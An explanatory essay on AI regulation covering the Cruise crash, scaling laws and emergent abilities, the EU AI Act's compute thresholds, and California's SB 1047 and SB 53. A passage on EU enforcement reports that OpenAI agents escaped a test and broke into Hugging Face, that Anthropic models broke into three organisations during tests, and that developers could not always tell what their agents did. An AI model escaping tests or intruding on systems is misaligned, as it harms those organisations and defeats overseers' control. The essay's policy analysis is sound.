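On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had at first shown it only video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis.

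California could regulate driverless cars without knowing in advance how dangerous they would be. It gave companies more freedom as they produced evidence, and withdrew some of Cruise's within 22 days of the crash. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, and Waymo kept its permits. This approach is close to what Collingridge recommended, because each decision was fairly easy to reverse. The industry's missed deadlines did little damage to the policy, since a permit does society almost no harm while nobody is ready to use it.

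The staged permit system depended heavily on companies' own reports, however, and Cruise did not report everything. Staged permits also work best when a regulator can count the machines, see where they are and stop them. A crash injures a few people at a time, so the early stages can provide evidence before many cars are on the road.

### Software that spreads without permits

Radiology and driverless cars are good evidence against assuming that a job will disappear soon after software beats people on a test. They also support the view of AI as a normal technology, whose effects depend on how quickly institutions adopt it. But they are weak evidence about how fast other AI systems will spread. Waymo has to buy cars, find places to charge and clean them, and get permission to operate, whereas a programmer can start using a new AI model the day it comes out.

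Misuse can be easier still. A criminal doesn't need FDA approval or malpractice insurance, and often doesn't need a reliable tool. If a network attack works only 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A taxi company could not operate with a system that failed 99 times out of 100, but an attacker might, as long as failed attempts require few resources and don't alert the defenders.

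## Language models and the European Union's AI Act

California could count the driverless cars on its streets and revoke a company's permit, but a language model can reach the public through a website on the day of its release, and people use it for purposes its developer never considered. The European Union's AI Act was originally drafted to regulate AI systems according to their purpose. Legislators were still negotiating it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Under that chapter, the riskiest models are identified mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. This makes sense only if training computation is a good indicator of what a model can do, and researchers disagree about how good it is.

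### Smooth progress in predicting text

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it with the same penalty as an image recognition network, −ln *p*, where *p* is now the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average penalty on text outside the training set.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on the size of the model, the amount of text and the amount of computation. They found that multiplying the computation by a given factor cut the loss by about the same proportion each time, as long as the model and its training text grew as well. As a formula,

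L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the computation and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. This pattern is called a scaling law, and it held while computation grew about 100 million times.

Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much computation, or about a million times. The curve must eventually flatten, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore uses a version with a floor, L(C) = L∞ + AC^(−α), where L∞ is the loss that no amount of computation can remove. It treats the law as a description of particular experiments, since the slope can differ between set-ups.

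A company can use a scaling law to estimate a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, before paying to train it. But no one can tell from an 11% lower loss whether the model can now pass a law exam or write a computer virus.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

An emergent ability is one that is almost absent in smaller models and appears in larger ones without anyone having predicted it from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored almost nothing on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, but the score jumped in a version trained with about 2 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. On MMLU, the exam benchmark from Steinhardt's forecasting contest, models trained with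 about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

One of the examples also shows how experts can misjudge why a model fails. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times as much computation.

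In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the sudden jumps might come from how researchers score the tests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, all-or-nothing scores jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and an answer counts only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right half the time, and the steps are independent, it solves 0.1% of the problems. At 60% per step it still solves only 0.6%, so a test of 100 problems could easily give a score of zero in both cases. Then the score takes off:

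| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A tester who gave marks for each step would have seen scores of 50, 60, 80, 90 and 95, with no jump.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in their original paper. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss was already falling as small models grew, while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring rule was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer to get partly right. They also could not work out from the falling loss how large a model had to be before its score rose. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, rejects the claim that the jumps disappear under a better measure. It also reports, in Schaeffer's favour,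 that most of the scoring rules in a large collection of language tests show no emergent abilities.

If an ability builds up gradually, as Schaeffer argues, testers may be able to predict it by scoring individual steps or by recording the probability a model gives to the right answer. But the all-or-nothing scores that Wei and colleagues used are often closer to what determines harm. A model that completes nine of the ten steps in a break-in doesn't get in, but a slightly better model may. Testers also have to know which steps to score, which is impossible for an ability nobody has thought of.

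Recent research has improved forecasts of language models' abilities, but how far to trust them remains unsettled. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) claims that developers can predict accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget. A month later, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) said that reliably predicting such abilities was an unsolved problem, even with carefully chosen measures.

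*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) suggests how both could be right. Accuracy often follows a simple curve under controlled conditions, but models with similar amounts of computation can differ widely after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The paper therefore estimates the best performance a given amount of computation makes possible, not typical performance. A company that changes little between its own models can probably forecast the next one fairly well. A regulator has to compare models from companies that use different methods, so it may find an estimate of the upper limit more useful.

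### From intended uses to general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It would ban a few uses and class others as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Makers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their data and make human supervision possible. Makers of chatbots would only have to ensure that users were told they were talking to a machine, and makers of most other software would have no new duties.

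Language models fit this scheme badly because the same model can write a poem, rank job applicants and explain a contract. If a small firm had built recruitment software on another company's model, it would have been responsible for the data and testing behind its product, despite knowing little about how the model was trained. The company that trained the model might have had no duties, because it had not chosen a high-risk use.

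The drafters did have some warning, since OpenAI had published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, 11 months before the proposal. The EU's member states had also added general-purpose AI to their version of the text, which they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. But they postponed deciding what the makers of general-purpose AI would have to do. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, even specialists expected some of ChatGPT's abilities to be years away. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, politicians could hardly postpone the decision any longer.

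In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the makers of language models. In November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. In December negotiators agreed on binding duties, with much of the detail left to a later code of practice. This agreement to change the draft law came about a year after ChatGPT's release, but the duties and penalties took effect much later.

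| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the final Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties and impose fines |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk systems |
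| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in regulated products |

### What developers must do

The Act has two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The higher level is for models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to the Commission's page on *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply.

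A rule of thumb in Kaplan and colleagues' paper is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) per token of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP. In a 2025 explanation, the European Commission said that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk.

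| Level | Duties |
|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| Models with systemic risk | All of the above, plus: test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft |

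Developers who release a model openly and free of charge are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Someone who modifies an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

Almost all of these are process rules, which require developers to test, document, report or disclose but don't forbid any model or use. The duty to reduce risks goes further, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A substantive rule would, for example, ban models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

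The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives some detail on how developers can meet the Act's requirements. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories with systemic-risk models promise to write a safety framework, decide in advance which levels of risk they will not accept, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. In return, they get a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of such models that do not sign must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

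Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on models and order changes. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) sets out this division of powers. In serious cases, the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

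### The delay of the high-risk rules

The original core of the Act is taking effect later than the chapter that legislators added. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before they were due to start and postponed them by 16 months. It also gave makers of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts another year. If the new dates hold, recruitment software will come under the Act's main rules more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

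The Omnibus postponed the duties on makers of high-risk systems because neither the detailed technical standards they were supposed to follow nor the national authorities were ready on time, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards will not postpone the duties automatically. The Omnibus also tightened the law by adding the ban on AI-made intimate images.

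### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office began enforcement by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety. About 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*.

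In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies about these incidents in October and sent further questions on 6 November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

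Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). This is a serious weakness in a law that relies heavily on reporting, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

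In December 2026, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

A formal case would have to settle whether the Act applies to a model under test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about this. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not cover the testing phase. A Commission official told reporters that the rules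 do not apply during a test, but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

The Commission could rely on Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures of risk assessment. But Article 55 applies only to models that meet the Act's definition, so a court could still side with the companies. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

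### How well the compute threshold works

A compute threshold has one large advantage over a test of abilities: a developer can calculate the number before training starts. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission therefore doesn't have to guess which abilities will appear, and a start-up without tens of millions of euros to spend on training will usually stay below the threshold. The Act's recitals, the explanations at the start of the law, treat computation as one approximation of ability rather than a direct measure of danger. They also say that people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release, as the extract in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* shows.

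The threshold also seems to have covered the right companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code of Practice and were subject to the Commission's questions about their most advanced models. A different threshold would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026 or settled whether the Act covers tests.

A fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the training computation of leading models doubles about every six months, or grows tenfold every 20 months. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 in December 2023 would have had to rise to 10^26 by August 2025, when the duties began, to stay equally close to the most advanced models.

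The threshold therefore catches more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Not all of them will be subject to the Act, but an office of about 125 people could still have to supervise far more models than legislators expected.

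Mistakes in the other direction are more worrying. Since 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, and these "reasoning" models do better when they can use more computation on each question. Google's Minerva benefited from a simple version of this in 2022, when Google had it answer each problem many times and took the most common answer.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, that might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its users ran it with 10,000 times as much computation. This exchange rate between training and inference computation is hypothetical. Few users could afford to run a model this way all day, but an attacker with one valuable target might need to do so only once.

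The Act's recitals include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in a model's training-compute total, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out. The extra training that teaches a model to reason therefore counts towards the total, but the computation used to run the finished model does not. *Beyond Training* (2026) found the same omission in every training-compute threshold it compared.

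Counting that computation too would be difficult because a developer can't know in advance how much each customer will use. Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold for models whose training lets them benefit from long reasoning. A related problem is that the computation needed for a dangerous ability is likely to fall over time because, as Wei and colleagues noted, an ability can appear at a smaller scale in a model trained on better text.

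The Act has three ways to correct the threshold:

1. A developer can argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP does not match the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.
2. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.
3. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which is a rule that it adopts without passing a new law. The European Parliament or the member states can block it.

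The Act obliges the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no formula or timetable. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. The higher threshold would spare developers of ordinary models some paperwork, but even more reasoning models would fall below it, and the Commission would have to find and designate the dangerous ones individually.

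Designation is the most promising correction because it depends on what a model can do. But the Commission has to know about a model to designate it, and companies report their own computation and test results. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders calling for the EU to build the capacity to check these claims.

### Too early or too late

In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years. They argued that the rules were unclear and would hold back innovation. One example was the Code of Practice, which was late and, in their view, went beyond the law. The duties for model developers were due to begin within weeks. The Commission refused, and its spokesman said "There is no pause", according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025).

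A year later, in the Omnibus, the EU accepted much of the companies' argument about the high-risk rules. Virkkunen had told EU ministers in June 2025, before the companies sent their letter, that they should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late (LB.ua's *Єврокомісія допускає відтермінування частини положень закону ЄС про штучний інтелект* (2025)). Without the standards, companies would not know how to comply, and the high-risk rules would mostly add to their legal costs.

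The compute threshold also gives some support to those who call the Act premature. Negotiators set it when the technology had been in wide use for only a year, and reasoning models soon weakened the link between training compute and ability. Critics of early regulation warn about this kind of mistake. But the Act's duties have held up better than the threshold, because testing a model, reporting incidents and protecting the model from theft are useful whether its abilities come from training or from long reasoning.

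Those who call the Act late point out that the Commission could not fine a model developer until 3 years and 8 months after the release of ChatGPT. By then the AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Benifei thinks the Act correctly anticipated such events but doubts that the AI Office has enough staff to enforce it. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, he and three other lawmakers also object that the EU dropped a plan to make it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm. Another government can also keep the EU from using its legal power to evaluate a model. The same report says that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls.

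The Commission's view that the Act showed foresight is half true. When enforcement began, Virkkunen said "Europe anticipated this development," according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The final Act did cover loss of control and AI-aided hacking before any public case of an AI agent breaking into a company on its own, but the 2021 proposal had no comparable duties for the developers of general-purpose models.

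For these models, the events of 2026 count against the two-year delay. If the Commission had agreed to it, developers' duties would have begun in August 2027, and the Commission could not have used the Act to question OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It might have had to rely on newspapers and whatever the companies chose to publish. However, the duties had applied for almost a year when the break-ins happened, and did not prevent them.

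## California's bills and the dispute over evidence

In 2024 California's legislators tried to set a limit beyond which an AI model would be too dangerous to release. The EU's AI Act sets no such limit. The California bill, SB 1047, dealt with disasters that no AI model had yet caused, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept much of SB 1047's reporting requirements but dropped the limit. Between the veto and the signing, researchers argued about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates a risk that has not yet materialised.

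### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, which both houses passed in late August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The computation threshold was ten times the EU's. Because a model had to meet both conditions, the bill would not have extended to ordinary models as computation became cheaper and training just above 10^26 operations fell below $100 million.

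The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers had duties at four points:

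1. Before training, they had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. They had to publish the protocol but could black out trade secrets.
2. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm or materially help someone to cause it. They also had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.
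3. Every year, they had to hire an independent auditor and send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer.
4. After a safety incident, they had 72 hours to report it to the Attorney General.

Most of these were process rules, but the bill also contained one important substantive rule, which forbade developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The Attorney General could have sued a developer, but no official would have licensed models in advance. A court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of its competitors. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used in training ($10 million for a $100 million training run), and 30% for a repeat violation.

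### The objections from Congress

The bill's opponents included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress, according to Roll Call (2024). In a letter published by the trade association NetChoice (2024), a coalition objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also thought that the science of testing models was too immature to support legal duties, and that companies would stop sharing their models openly if they could be liable for what other people did with them.

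To support her claim about mass casualties, Lofgren cited a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The paper concluded that existing research was insufficient to tell how much danger openly released models add. A shortage of research is less reassuring than studies that looked for a danger and did not find it.

Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with weapons as a potential threat from their models, and that his bill mainly required tests the large companies had already promised to do. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until testing standards were completely clear. The Nation (2024) disputed another of Lofgren's claims, that the bill forced companies to follow official guidance that did not exist. The bill only required them to consider such guidance.

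On 15 August Lofgren and seven colleagues wrote to Newsom that the bill would bring "very little public safety benefit", as Government Technology reported. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that there was no evidence to justify such a restrictive law. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. To show that the science was unsettled, they cited Rylan Schaeffer's paper on emergent abilities, which they said had debunked earlier claims about language models. This overstated the paper's argument, because Schaeffer had questioned how suddenly abilities appear but had not disputed that models were improving.

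Even so, Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's whistleblower protections and said that its public reporting requirements would improve transparency.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. His message contained three main criticisms:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the public could get a false sense of security.
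- It ignored how people used a model. A large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
- It was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

The first criticism has held up fairly well, because reasoning models have since made training computation a poorer guide to ability. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the state with no such duties for any model. Senator Wiener complained in a statement that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

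Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might well be justified if it rested on evidence and science. His message did not say what evidence would be enough.

### The case for a high standard of evidence

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that "highly committal" policy should have to meet a high evidentiary standard, because a major law based on a poor understanding of a risk may do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal", but the term presumably covers rules that are expensive to follow or difficult to undo, such as a ban on releasing certain models.

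The researchers thought much riskier models were likely to appear soon and wanted a system to detect dangerous abilities early. They also supported transparency requirements for advanced models, though they saw no solid evidence for the compute thresholds in European and American policy.

They wanted studies to measure marginal risk, which is the danger a system adds beyond what people could do without it. Suppose 1,000 people try to write a computer virus using a search engine and 20 succeed, while 30 succeed in a similar group using an AI model. The model's marginal risk is the ten extra viruses. Counting all 30 would blame the model for viruses that people would have written anyway.

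SB 1047 already contained a crude version of this test. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The answer depends heavily on the point of comparison. Suppose each new model raises the success rate by a fifth over the last. No single release looks alarming, but after five releases the rate is about 2.5 times (1.2^5) what it was at the start. A regulator who wants to know how much danger AI has added should therefore keep comparing new models with a world without AI, even after people have stopped working without it. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz went further than the researchers and argued that governments should not create new rules until they understand the marginal risk.

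Bommasani and colleagues proposed four milestones: a classification of the risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches conditions to policy responses. The newsletter Transformer compared the blueprint to if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Their appeal is that people who disagree about whether or when a model will gain the ability to help build a weapon can still agree on what should happen if one does.

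### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, called these milestones "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. A published database of AI risks arguably already met the first. Their larger objection was that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for more of it will systematically neglect some dangers.

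One bias in the evidence comes from what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it, so other developers could not learn from the failure.

Some effects are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about an ethnic group. Subtler prejudice in the words a model associates with different people is harder to detect, and a model's effects on society are even harder to predict in a laboratory.

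A third bias favours dangers that have already caused damage. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before it broke up during launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that this record made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, all nine would still succeed about 5% of the time.

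Casper and colleagues distinguish process rules from substantive rules. They argue that a poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it strengthens the case for process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it needs developers to test their models and report what they find. They list 15 goals for governments, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine of the 15 and partly met five. The United States had fully met one, by setting up a government institute to study AI safety.

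### Is the tobacco comparison fair?

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which funded research that cast doubt on the harm they did, then argued the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. They set a passage from the congressional Democrats beside similar-sounding passages from 1965 congressional testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which.

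But similar wording doesn't show that the arguments are equally bad. By 1965 researchers had been linking smoking to lung cancer for 15 years, and the US Surgeon General had reported that it caused the disease in men. Anyone who said the evidence was too thin was disputing the cause of deaths that had already happened. Lofgren was right that no AI model had caused mass casualties. Unlike tobacco companies, several AI companies also publicly warned that their products could become dangerous.

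The fossil-fuel comparison is closer, because scientists predicted much of the damage from climate change before they could observe it. The ozone layer is an even closer comparison. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that the gases in spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The ban was a substantive rule against a risk that had not yet materialised, and it turned out to be justified. However, chemists could explain how the gases destroyed ozone and test the reactions in a laboratory, whereas nobody has an equally reliable theory of what the next AI model will be able to do.

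The tobacco case supports one of Casper and colleagues' main points. Cigarette makers knew more about the dangers than they admitted, so a duty to disclose their research would have helped the public even if legislators were not ready to restrict smoking.

Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen researchers who called for a high standard of evidence had company ties that their paper did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. Readers should have been told this, although a conflict of interest is only a reason to check an argument carefully. When the group published again in July 2025, it listed such ties.

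### Do process rules stay cheap?

Casper and colleagues say that a badly chosen compute threshold will make some companies do unnecessary paperwork, which they call "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out the most burdensome tasks, such as risk assessments.

This is convincing for a register of models but less so for the whole list. One of the 15 goals is to let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents can lose them a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues want the law to require such documents partly so that the fear of lawsuits will make developers more careful. That may well be good policy, but it would bring lawsuits and delayed products as well as paperwork.

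Costs can also grow after a law passes. A fixed compute threshold gradually covers more companies, as in the EU, and each new state law can add another deadline, form and definition. Large companies can absorb these costs more easily than small ones. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that SB 1047 would strengthen the companies that already dominated the field.

Some companies also fear that process rules will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that legislators would adopt any later restrictions because the new information had persuaded them. They think it would be strange to protect a democracy from learning about the products it uses.

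Process rules are therefore less burdensome than bans, but only if they apply to few companies and impose limited duties. SB 53 largely meets both conditions.

### The expert report of June 2025

In September 2024 Newsom had asked three scholars to advise the state on AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had signed the call for a high evidentiary standard. Its first author, Rishi Bommasani, became one of the two lead writers of the scholars' report.

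In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took a broader view of evidence than the veto had suggested. They wrote that evidence-based policy should draw on predictions, simulations, historical cases and deliberate attempts to make systems fail, as well as on observed harm. Like Collingridge, they warned that early choices about a technology can become hard to change. They recommended that the state "trust but verify" companies' claims through public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reports. They did not endorse or oppose any particular bill.

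A month later, all seventeen researchers from 2024 and three others recommended policies to produce evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, and protect independent researchers from being sued or banned when they probe a model for weaknesses. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used uncertainty to prevent regulation. They still recommended focusing on marginal risk, but added that some defences are worth having however large or small that risk is. Better protected software, for example, helps protect against human hackers as well as AI.

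By then the two camps mostly agreed on what governments should do first. They still differed in emphasis on how much evidence should come before a ban, but a legislator could write a useful bill without settling that question.

### SB 53

Wiener wrote that bill too. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large and have additional duties. By "catastrophic risk", the law means a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The duties are as follows:

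1. Safety framework. Large developers must publish a document that explains how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, which safeguards they use and how they protect the model against theft. They must review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days along with the reasons for it.
2. Reports on new models. When a developer releases a model, it must publish the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
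3. Internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company. The default is every three months.
4. Incidents. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
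5. Whistleblowers. Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports.
6. Honesty. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue over $500 million |
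| Ban on release | If the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

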